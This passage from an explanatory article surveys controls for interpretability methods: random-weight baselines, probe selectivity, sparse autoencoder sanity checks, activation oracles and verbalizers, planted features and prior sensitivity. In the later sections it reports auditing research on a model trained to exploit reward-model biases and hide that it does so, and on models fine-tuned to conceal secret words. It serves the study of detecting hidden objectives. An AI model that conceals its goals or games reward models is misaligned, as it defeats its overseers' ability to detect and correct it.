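*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result of the weight test depends on the images. In a picture with one main object, a map that reflects the classifier and a map that only traces the picture will both highlight that object. The paper used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in these images, and its maps differed from those for a random network. The weights therefore do affect its maps, but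 the original images were poorly suited to showing this. Controls are most informative on inputs where the network and the prior would produce different outputs.

### Random labels for probes

A probe with many adjustable weights can learn a task by itself, even if the activations contain little more than the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained probes to predict those labels. A probe can learn this control task only by memorizing each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

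| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large neural probe can memorize nearly anything, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting such probes, did not reliably help.

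Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 and 31.4, which suggests that training added more than the accuracies indicate. Word identities are easier to read from the untrained network, and a probe can use them as a shortcut. This shortcut is less available on ELMo's second layer, so the probe must rely more on something that ELMo learned from context.

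Two later papers dispute what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has one label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorization, which makes it quite unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts a language model, and the probe scored 74.48% on random labels. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe and not also from the representation.

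Selectivity is still useful for showing how much room the probe had to memorize, but these objections are reasons not to treat it as the model's share of the accuracy. A selectivity of 26 doesn't mean that ELMo supplied 26 points of accuracy and the probe supplied the other 71.2.

A control that uses random labels should preserve the shortcut the probe is suspected of using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One of the paper's controls keeps that shortcut available by shuffling the real labels only among activations from the same position. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive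 example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control probes' by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes were detecting more than position.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by automated interpretability. A language model reads text that activates a dictionary entry and writes an explanation of the entry. Then a language model uses the explanation to predict which other text activates it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether a high score requires a trained model. They trained TopK dictionaries on five versions of Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

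- the normal trained model
- the model at the start of training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input)
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding every time the token appeared

The scores are based on 100 sampled entries per dictionary. For the largest Pythia, the trained and randomized models had overlapping scores, while the version that received noise scored near chance. For the smallest Pythia, the randomized models scored relatively low, so the test can work in some settings. But a high average score on a large model is not evidence that the dictionary found anything the model learned.

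The results for the version with noise help explain why. A random network still gives the same token a consistent vector wherever it appears. Most entries for the randomized models responded to one or a few tokens, such as "Fest" or "small", which made them easy to explain. When fresh noise removes that consistency, the explanations stop working.

Random layers can also preserve a sparse structure that was already in the input. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zeros and D contains a direction for each entry. Multiplying by random weights W gives

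Wx = (WD)z

The list z hasn't changed, so a dictionary can recover it by learning the directions WD instead of D. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments a small random network seemed to preserve the sparse structure or even add to it. They do not establish which effect matters more in Pythia.

A random network therefore still has structure, and a dictionary with a "Fest" entry may be describing it accurately. Comparing the random network with the trained one tests only whether training was necessary for the result. Adebayo and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation that persists after randomization may still be informative about the architecture.

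Similar averages can also hide differences between individual entries. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Some entries that responded to many tokens still scored highly because their explanations fitted the pattern. In the randomized models, entries did not become broader in later layers, and the broader ones usually had worse explanations. Heap and colleagues conclude that the average score is inadequate, not that dictionaries find nothing in trained models.

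Checking each feature separately can distinguish the two cases. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in the raw dimensions of three models, counting a feature as discoverable if its score reached 0.75, and repeated the search with random weights. With random weights, none of the 175 features reached that score in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in Mistral 7B. The paper attributes those 11 to similarities between input embeddings that persist when the weights are random. An unsupervised search of 200 candidates in the random-weight Mistral 7B found only one feature, which grouped "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

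Repeating the dictionary's training also helps characterize individual entries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. Entries that reappeared in almost none of the other runs tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations of these entries, compared with 11.3% for entries that reappeared in almost all of the other runs.

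### Freezing part of the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the dictionary instead of the target model. They asked whether standard tests can tell if a dictionary has learned its directions or its patterns of activity. Using activations from a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, they trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries with three kinds of restriction:

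- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but the cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or more.
- A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each entry, and learns only the thresholds and directions.

The scores below are for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest entries across a batch of examples instead of within each example. Concept prediction uses the single best entry for each concept, and chance is 0.5. Fact editing tests whether changing some entries can change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its answer for the language Parisians speak as French.

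| Test | Full training | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
| Concept prediction | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Fact editing | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |

In automated interpretability, the soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. In concept prediction, the dictionary with a frozen decoder achieved 87% of the fully trained dictionary's improvement over chance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries, some will match a concept by luck.

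The paper's summary overstates the result when it describes the baselines as matching full training. It reports the concept score from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, but neither baseline matched full training on both. Across 30 comparisons per test, full training was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for concept prediction and 20 for fact editing. These tests can often detect that a dictionary has learned its directions, but the differences are small enough that a good score without a baseline is weak evidence of such learning.

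The baselines also contain more information from the model than you might expect from their names, because all of them train on Gemma's real activations. The frozen decoder in the table started with random directions that matched the covariance of those activations. Its variance explained fell to 0.430 when the directions were spread evenly instead. The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 still lets 36% of a direction's squared length come from training (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces that share to about 10%. Variance explained dropped to 0.691 with that limit, but fact editing still scored 0.681, so the editing result doesn't depend much on the extra freedom.

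Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery on synthetic data. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each dictionary the correct size and number of active entries. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a variant with a nested dictionary) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance.

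In a more realistic version of the test, some directions were much more common than others. All four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. The test assumes that directions become active independently, which real features probably don't. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to full training. But the test shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the directions that produced them.

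### Text inversion

For a verbalizer, the simplest control is to supply activations from elsewhere. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied models that had each been fine-tuned on a different word, and counted how often the descriptions of one model mentioned another model's word. This was rare except for generic words. For versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models fine-tuned on a different word. A mention of "book" therefore multiplies the odds that a model was fine-tuned on that word by at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, even if the verbalizer always mentions it for the correct model. If a word appeared in only 1% of the descriptions of other models, a mention could multiply the odds by up to 100.

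Activation oracles have a less obvious problem, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026). Much of an oracle's training is predicting the words near an activation. When someone asks what the model is uncertain about, the oracle can guess the surrounding text and answer from that, as a reader of the text could. The text inverters described earlier show that this is feasible. One that Li and colleagues trained reproduced texts almost word for word when given all of their activations.

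Jakkli and colleagues tested oracles for Qwen3 models on three tasks where the nearby text doesn't reveal the answer. The oracle had to predict the result of an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, tell whether a user's preference had changed the model's answer when its reasoning never mentioned the user, and identify what was missing from an incomplete puzzle. It scored at or near chance on all three. On the arithmetic task, it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.

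The oracle did better at explaining why a model had started to revise its reasoning. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning, the oracle's correct answers mostly repeated keywords from just before the activation. The oracle could also answer from its own knowledge, which dominated its answers on topics that Chinese models censor. Jakkli and colleagues therefore recommend running oracles without activations as a standard check.

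Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that one of these failures came partly from the scoring. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "no" regardless of the question. If an oracle starts at 50:1 in favour of "no", an activation that favours "yes" by 10:1 still leaves "no" ahead by 5:1. On a task about user influence, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUROC was 0.83 when they compared the scores it gave to "yes" and "no". An oracle's answer can therefore stay the same under a control even when the oracle is using information from the activation, so researchers should compare probabilities where possible.

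The same paper introduces AObench, a set of tests for oracles. One of them, "Not Just Reading Tokens", gives the oracle activations from the same words after different contexts. Suppose a model writes "Wait" after an arithmetic error in one run and after misreading the question in another. The activations differ because they also depend on the preceding text. An oracle that recovers only the word "Wait" will give the same answer twice, while one that uses more of the activation can give different answers.

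An oracle that passes this test is not reading only the selected words, but it may still be recovering earlier text. This happened in the edit experiment, where answers changed because nearby keywords had changed. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last activation almost always identifies the entire prompt, so no choice of words can completely rule out text inversion.

A researcher can test whether the oracle adds anything by training a second model on the same questions and giving it the full preceding text instead of activations. Bauer and colleagues ran this comparison once and found that the two performed similarly, though they don't consider the result strong evidence. If it holds, oracles would offer little extra help in monitoring a model whose text is available. They could still show whether a particular activation contains a given piece of information, which the text alone cannot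 show.

These controls are more useful if the oracle hasn't been trained to pass them, because rewarding an oracle for changing its answers can teach it to vary them without making them more accurate. Bauer and colleagues tried reinforcement learning that partly rewarded an oracle for giving different answers when the activations came from a different context. Some test scores rose and others fell.

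### Choosing the control

A result can be far above chance and still be no better than the result from a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. With 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would be positive by chance.

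The paper repeated the mistake on purpose with a randomly weighted BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activity patterns appeared to track whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes those correlations, but the correction doesn't help when a random network does encode a property, as with the word identities in Hewitt and Liang's untrained network. The paper therefore recommends comparing results with random networks as well as with chance. If a trained model scores higher than all 19 random networks in a comparison, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

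Complete randomization is only one possible control. Randomizing everything except the embeddings tests whether the later layers learned something the embeddings didn't already contain. Randomizing one block tests that block's contribution. Randomly rotating the activations preserves the distances between them but mixes the units, so it suits tests of claims about individual units. A partly trained copy of the model can show when a property appeared during training. None of these controls solves the problem that the paper describes as more fundamental, which is that several explanations can fit the trained model equally well.

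The table matches common claims with controls, and its last column gives one way in which a claim could pass and still be wrong.

| Claim | Control | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned this property in training | Random weights, same inputs | The model may not use the property |
| The activations make this property easy to read | Random labels that preserve likely shortcuts, such as word or position | The probe may use a shortcut nobody considered |
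| The dictionary learned its directions from the model | A dictionary of the same size with frozen random directions | The learned directions may not be the ones the model uses |
| The unit is responsible for the grass in its picture | The same generator and settings with other units | The generator may add grass to whatever the unit does respond to |
| The description is about this activation | Activations from other inputs | The prior may have chosen between similar readings |
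| The oracle uses more than the selected words | The same words after different text | The oracle may be recovering the earlier text |
| The oracle reveals something a reader of the text would miss | A model trained on the full text without activations | The text-only model may be weaker for other reasons |
| The answer didn't come from the verbalizer's own knowledge | The same question without activations | The activation may identify the subject while the verbalizer supplies the facts |

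## Planting a known feature and checking whether it comes back

A null control removes information from the target model. A researcher can also add information by training a feature into the model, then run the interpretability method with the same prior as before and check whether the feature appears in the output.

The test is most informative when the prior makes the planted feature unlikely. Suppose a method's prior favours pictures of whole birds over pictures of cut-up birds by 1,000 to 1, and the method still returns a cut-up bird as its most probable picture. The target model must then have favoured the cut-up bird by more than 1,000 to 1. If the prior had favoured cut-up birds, the method could have returned one whatever the target model had learned. But the prior must not rule the feature out, because a generator that cannot draw cut-up birds will never return one.

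A planted feature may fail to appear in the method's output because the prior outweighed the evidence, because the target did not learn the feature, or because the feature is missing from the activations that the method received. Researchers therefore need a separate check that the feature is there, such as testing the target's behaviour or training a linear probe on the same activations.

### Networks trained on altered photographs

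In the 2016 paper that introduced DGN-AM, Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the coherent shapes, natural colours and sharp textures in their pictures came from the target network or the generator. They trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes, half made up of ordinary ImageNet photographs and half of altered ones. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the pieces for the first network, rearranging the colour channels for the second, and blurring the images for the third.

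They then used the same generator to visualize output units for both kinds of class. Units for ordinary classes often produced sharp, coherent pictures with natural colours. Units for altered classes produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details. The generator was the same for every unit, and its training on ordinary photographs did not bias it towards the alterations, so they must have come from the networks.

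However, the test doesn't measure how much of a picture comes from the generator. The researchers judged the pictures by eye, and nobody measured how much less probable the generator makes a cut-up bird than a whole one. The calculation above requires those prior odds. The test also can't separate the network's contribution from the generator's in the ordinary pictures. When a unit for an ordinary class produces a whole bird, both may have made that result more likely.

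The planted features were also unusually strong. Each altered class had its own output unit, and training directly rewarded that unit for responding to altered photographs of the class. The same prior might override a hidden unit's slight preference for cut-up shapes.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a second planting test because units for dog breeds often produced patches of fur instead of a whole dog. To check whether the generator caused this, they took five classes, including school bus and Irish terrier, and moved the photographs with a standard view of the whole object into new classes. After retraining, the new units produced an entire bus with wheels and windows, and a terrier standing on its feet.

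The generator could therefore produce these things when they activated a unit. In the original classes, only 2% of the school bus photographs and 4% of the terrier photographs showed such a view, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings, whose pictures often showed the whole object. The patches of fur probably reflected what the original units had learned.

### Questions that a verbalizer can answer by itself

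It is harder to surprise a verbalizer, because a language model already knows so much. Earlier tests of verbalizers asked for facts such as the currency of a country or the company behind a product. Li and colleagues checked whether these tests required activations at all. They compared two verbalizers with an ordinary language model that received the original text and the question:

- LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about the activations from every position in a text.
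- Patchscopes needs no training. It inserts a single activation into a language model while that model processes a prompt, and the model then continues the prompt.

All three were based on the same language model as the target. Over six kinds of fact, the text-only model averaged 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, LIT also averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. For Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.68, 0.61 and 0.27. (Rerunning Patchscopes on Llama with the computations in a different order raised its average from 0.38 to 0.49, so small differences in its scores mean little.)

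LIT never received the text, so it must have used the activations. To answer "dollar", it had to recover from them that the text was about the United States, but it could then supply the currency from what it learned in its own training. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that LIT read any knowledge stored in the target model.

Li and colleagues then planted facts that the verbalizers had not learned. They created a dataset, PersonaQA, that gives each made-up person a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. It has three versions. In the first, the facts fit stereotypes about the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the facts are shuffled, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, the names and facts are invented, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball. They fine-tuned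 a separate target model on biographies and interviews from each version, but did not train the verbalizers on any of these texts.

| Facts the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are averages over the six attributes for Llama 3.1 8B. LIT's accuracy on countries alone fell from 0.72 with plausible facts to 0.03 with shuffled ones. When the verbalizers received activations from the target with shuffled facts, their answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than they matched the facts the target had learned. They could guess "Pakistan" from the name alone, and that guess overrode any information about France in the activations.

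LIT's lead over the text-only model on plausible facts is weak evidence that LIT read those facts from the target model. Only the first 20 tokens of each answer counted, which could have favored LIT because it had learned to answer briefly, while the text-only model tended to give long answers.

The zeros for invented facts are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target had learned the facts, but a model can store a fact in its weights without representing it in every activation. The verbalizers received activations from the first 15 of the target's 32 layers, and the target might retrieve a person's favourite sport in a later layer, or only when asked about it. The verbalizers had also never seen the word "Zephyrball", so they might not have written it even if the activations clearly encoded it.

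### Checking the chance level

To see whether knowing the facts would help, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer's language model on invented facts as well. This version had 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute. When the target had learned the same facts, Patchscopes averaged 0.35, LIT averaged 0.24, and a linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged 0.25. When they replaced the target with one that had never learned the facts, Patchscopes averaged 0.37 and LIT averaged 0.27.

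Removing the knowledge from the target didn't lower the scores, so the answers must have come from the verbalizers. A researcher who tested only the first target could easily have taken the same scores as evidence that the verbalizers were reading the answers from it.

It is less clear that the verbalizers recalled facts about particular people. With ten equally common answers, one random guess is correct 10% of the time. Patchscopes gets 32 attempts, because it inserts the activation at each of 32 layers, and it counts as correct if any of the outputs contains the answer. If these were independent random guesses, at least one would be correct with probability

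1 − 0.9³² = 0.97

Patchscopes' outputs are not independent, but it could still have reached its averages by listing a few familiar answers. For example, a method that named the same four of the ten answers for every person would score 0.4.

LIT gives only one answer, so it is less likely to be right by chance. But if one food were much more common than the others, LIT could score well by always naming it. Li and colleagues suspect a similar problem with the shuffled facts, where Patchscopes scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. There are few common sports and games, so Patchscopes' 32 outputs will sometimes include the correct one by luck.

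The linear probe's average score of 0.25 is above the 0.1 expected from guessing, but uneven answers could explain some of the difference. The score is therefore only modest evidence that the planted facts were in the activations. If the probe had provided stronger evidence, the zeros in the earlier test would have counted more heavily against the verbalizers.

### A hidden objective and a copied verbalizer

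Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a more successful recovery. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective, the model that had learned from invented documents about an Oxford study. The documents listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

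An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to work out that the target model was knowingly exploiting biases in reward models. Agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could do this without access to the target's training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found NLA descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none that connected them to reward models.

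But this verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so a correct answer could have come from its own weights instead of the activation. The same is true of the PersonaQA verbalizers that learned the invented facts.

Some evidence suggests that the activations contributed. Earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias at the layer the NLA read. The NLAs for a later layer did not mention reward models, although they had presumably started from the same altered weights. If the weights alone were responsible, the choice of layer should have mattered less. The weights may still have supplied details, such as the name of the study, after the activation had indicated reward models.

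To separate the two sources, a researcher could run the same verbalizer on activations from the unaltered Haiku 3.5. If the verbalizer still mentions reward-model bias, its own weights are enough to produce the answer.

### Reusing a reader from the original model

A cleaner solution is to train the verbalizer on the original model and use it unchanged on the altered one, so that it is never trained on the planted feature. If the prompt is also the same in every run, only the activation can cause a systematic difference between the verbalizer's descriptions of the two models. Its prior still affects every description, but in the same way for both models.

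Anthropic reports that activation oracles can work in this setting. It trained them on activations from original models and tested them on fine-tuned versions with secrets or unwanted behaviour. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tasks. The exception was a task where ordinary prompting could elicit the target's secret.

In one task, based on the game Taboo, researchers fine-tune a target model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle has to name the word from the target's activations. This may be easier than PersonaQA because the secret is an ordinary word, such as "moon", that the oracle can already produce. The target also relies on the word to give hints throughout the game, so the word is more likely to be represented in the activations.

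Reusing an oracle rules out stored knowledge of the secret, but the oracle can still make its own inferences. Anthropic gives the example of a target that represents several facts about a user but hasn't inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine those facts and report "Irish" as though the target had already inferred it. Likewise, an oracle that finds night, tides and craters in an activation could infer "moon".

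Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, fine-tuned three Taboo versions of each of four models, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They then tested NLA verbalizers trained on the original models on the twelve fine-tuned ones. The verbalizers named the correct word in 14% to 27% of their descriptions, depending on the model, although the word itself appeared in only 3 of the 384 conversations.

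The strongest evidence comes from positions where the three versions of a model received identical text. At one position in a prompt asking for the secret word, the verbalizer described trivia about the moon for the first version, word associations for "ship" for the second, and snow and ice vocabulary for the third. Text inversion cannot explain these differences, because a verbalizer that only reconstructed the text would have given the same description for all three.

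Across all positions with identical text, the verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B named the target's own secret word 12.2% of the time and one of the other two words 2.8% of the time. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 22.2% and 0.34%. We can use these rates to calculate how much evidence a mention provides.

Suppose we know that a Qwen model is hiding either "moon" or "ship" and have no reason to favour either. The 2.8% covers two words, so each wrong word appears about 1.4% of the time. If these averages apply to "moon", a description that mentions it gives odds of

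12.2 / 1.4 = 8.7

in favour of "moon". For Gemma-3-12B, the same calculation gives about 130. A verbalizer that mentioned "moon" out of habit would do so for all three versions, which would bring the ratio closer to 1.

### Describing only what fine-tuning changed

A researcher can use the unaltered model as a baseline by subtracting its activation from the altered model's on the same text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) applied this to 20 secret words in each of four models. The verbalizers were trained only on ordinary activations from the original models, but for most of the altered models, their descriptions of the differences included the secret word.

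The secret word appeared most often at positions before the user's prompt, in the fixed text that tells the model it is an assistant. Because the prompt comes later, it doesn't affect the activations at these positions. An auditor could look for a secret there without guessing which question would bring it out or having the altered model generate any text.

The study then trained the verbalizers further, rewarding them for naming the secret words of six of the altered models, and tested them on seven models with other secret words. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the correct word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. To check whether the verbalizer had just learned to mention more concrete nouns, the study also counted how often the descriptions named other models' secret words. These words mostly appeared in less than 2% of descriptions, except for "snow", which appeared in up to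 12.6% for some models with a different secret word. For Gemma-3-12B, the share naming the correct word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

Less specific planted features were harder to recover. In another test, models were fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage people to take part in extreme sports. An agent read the descriptions and tried to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and a grader scored its answers from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 2.67 with NLA descriptions and 3.18 with an activation oracle. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80.

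The study attributes part of the gap to the format of the NLA descriptions. They usually began with a label, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned financial advice only in passing or not at all. The agent took the repeated labels as the main finding. Here the planted feature still appeared in some descriptions, but the prior added so much other material that the agent overlooked it.

A verbalizer also can't always be reused after its model has been trained further. The verbalizers reconstructed activations from lightly fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models about as well as those from the originals. But for Llama 3.3 70B, the fraction of variance explained fell by an average of 0.31 on prompts about the secret. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, reconstruction was so poor that the verbalizer was unusable. A verbalizer's failure to mention a feature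 in such a model is not evidence that the feature is absent.

### Oracles that cannot read a familiar secret

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words. They trained an activation oracle on each version and another on the original model. The oracles trained on the altered models were worse at reading them than the oracle trained on the original. Training an oracle on an altered model may also make its answers harder to attribute.

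For models that had learned to give hints, the oracle trained on the original model named the exact word 94% of the time. Accuracy was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and only 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret word. Every oracle did worse on models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

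The problem depended on the word rather than the model. Bersia and Gaintseva trained one model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on the leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while an oracle trained on the moon model did the reverse.

A linear probe trained on the oracle's own activations identified the missing word far more often than chance. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the correct word more consistently than removing it from other layers. The oracle had therefore received the information but had learned not to output it.

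Bersia and Gaintseva do not identify the exact computation responsible. One possible explanation is that an oracle trained on the leaf model gets some trace of "leaf" in every training example. Because the trace would never help the oracle choose between answers, the oracle would learn to ignore it. The results come from five words and one family of models, so it is unclear how common such failures are. But they show that an oracle's failure to report a planted feature can come from the oracle itself, even when another method can read the feature from the same activations.

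### Designing a planting test

These experiments suggest several requirements for a planted feature and ways to check each one:

- The prior should make the feature unlikely. The researcher can run the method on the unaltered model first and count how often the feature appears. A verbalizer that often mentions books is a poor test of whether a model is hiding the word "book".
- The method must still be able to express the feature. An unexpected use of a familiar word is a better choice than an invented word, unless the purpose is to test whether the verbalizer can produce new words.
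- The text should not reveal the feature. A language model that receives the text without the activations should do no better than chance.
- The reader should not have learned the feature. The simplest way to ensure this is to train the reader on the original model only.
- The activations should contain the feature. A linear probe can check this, provided that the researcher tests it on new examples and knows its chance level.

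The unaltered model is the basic control, but it has neither a Taboo model's secret word nor its training in the game. Suppose the target's secret word is "moon", and a verbalizer writes "moon" because it detects a guessing game and quizzes often mention the moon. Comparing the target with the unaltered model would make this look like a successful recovery. Testing a second model, trained on the same game with the word "ship", would reveal the mistake, because the verbalizer would write "moon" for that model too.

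Researchers should also plant features that differ in how unlikely the prior makes them. Suppose a verbalizer's prior odds are 1:100 for naming "moon" and 1:10,000 for naming "quartz". If each altered model's activations favour its own secret word by 1,000 to 1, the posterior odds are

moon: 1/100 × 1,000 = 10

quartz: 1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1

The verbalizer will usually name "moon" and usually omit "quartz", even though the activations provide equally strong evidence for both. A test that used only common words would therefore overestimate how often the verbalizer recovers rare ones.

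## Changing the prior and measuring what moves

Planting a feature tests a method on a model that a researcher has altered. To find out how much an output about the original model depends on the prior, a researcher can keep the model fixed, change the prior and measure the change in the output. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. According to *bayprior* (Penn, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies in draft guidance to show that a clinical trial's conclusions hold under different priors.

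### Strengthening and weakening the prior

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, change how much the whole prior counts by raising it to a power α close to 1:

new posterior ∝ prior^α × likelihood

Raising the prior to a power above 1 strengthens it, and raising it to a power below 1 weakens it. The next step is to scale the likelihood in the same way, which is similar to collecting more or less data.

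In the earlier example of the dog and the wolf, the prior odds were 9:1 and the likelihood ratio was 2:1. If the prior has power α and the likelihood has power β, then

ln(posterior odds) = α × 2.20 + β × 0.69

Raising α by 0.1 adds 0.22 to the log odds, and raising β by 0.1 adds 0.07. The prior therefore has about three times as much influence as the activation, which matches the earlier split of 76% to 24%.

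Most posteriors have no formula this simple, so Kallioinen and colleagues work from random samples. They give each sample a weight of prior^(α − 1) and recalculate the result. Suppose a method produces 18 samples of "dog" and one of "wolf", with prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. For α = 1.1, each "dog" has a weight of 0.9^0.1 = 0.990 and the "wolf" has a weight of 0.1^0.1 = 0.794. The new odds are

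18 × 0.990 / 0.794 = 22.4

which equals 9^1.1 × 2, so there was no need to run the method again.

Reweighting is reliable only for small changes to the prior, because larger changes give most of the weight to a few samples. Kallioinen and colleagues' software smooths the largest weights and warns the user when an estimate is unreliable. Reweighting also can't add an output that no sample contained, so if none of the 19 samples was "fox", no weighting will produce it.

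### Conflict or uninformative data

Kallioinen and colleagues measure how far a numerical result moves by calculating the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between its distributions before and after the change. They divide this distance by the change in log₂ α to get the sensitivity, and treat 0.05 or more as a sign that the result is sensitive. For a standard bell curve, 0.05 corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles. Researchers can choose another threshold if smaller or larger changes matter to them.

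| Sensitivity to the prior | Sensitivity to the likelihood | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The data determine the result |
| High | High | The prior and the data may conflict |
| High | Low | The data are uninformative, or the prior is overwhelming them |

In one example, a model predicted people's body fat from 13 measurements, and every coefficient had the same prior, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient for wrist size had a sensitivity of 0.12 to the prior and 0.09 to the likelihood. No other coefficient's sensitivity to the prior exceeded 0.03. Wrists vary much less than waists, so the wrist coefficient has to be larger to have the same effect, and the prior was pulling it towards zero. Scaling each prior to the spread of its measurement moved the wrist coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86 and reduced its sensitivity to the prior to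 zero.

Suppose a researcher expects an event in 1 of every 1,000 cases and observes none in 100 cases. That observation has a probability of 90% if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and 99% if it is 1 in 10,000. The data are uninformative because they barely distinguish the two rates, so the researcher's estimate depends mostly on the prior.

A result can be highly sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood without the two conflicting, so the direction of the change matters too. In the dog and wolf example, strengthening either one makes "dog" more probable, so they agree. If the activation favoured "wolf" by 20:1 instead, strengthening the prior would favour "dog" and strengthening the likelihood would favour "wolf". The wrist coefficient also moved in opposite directions.

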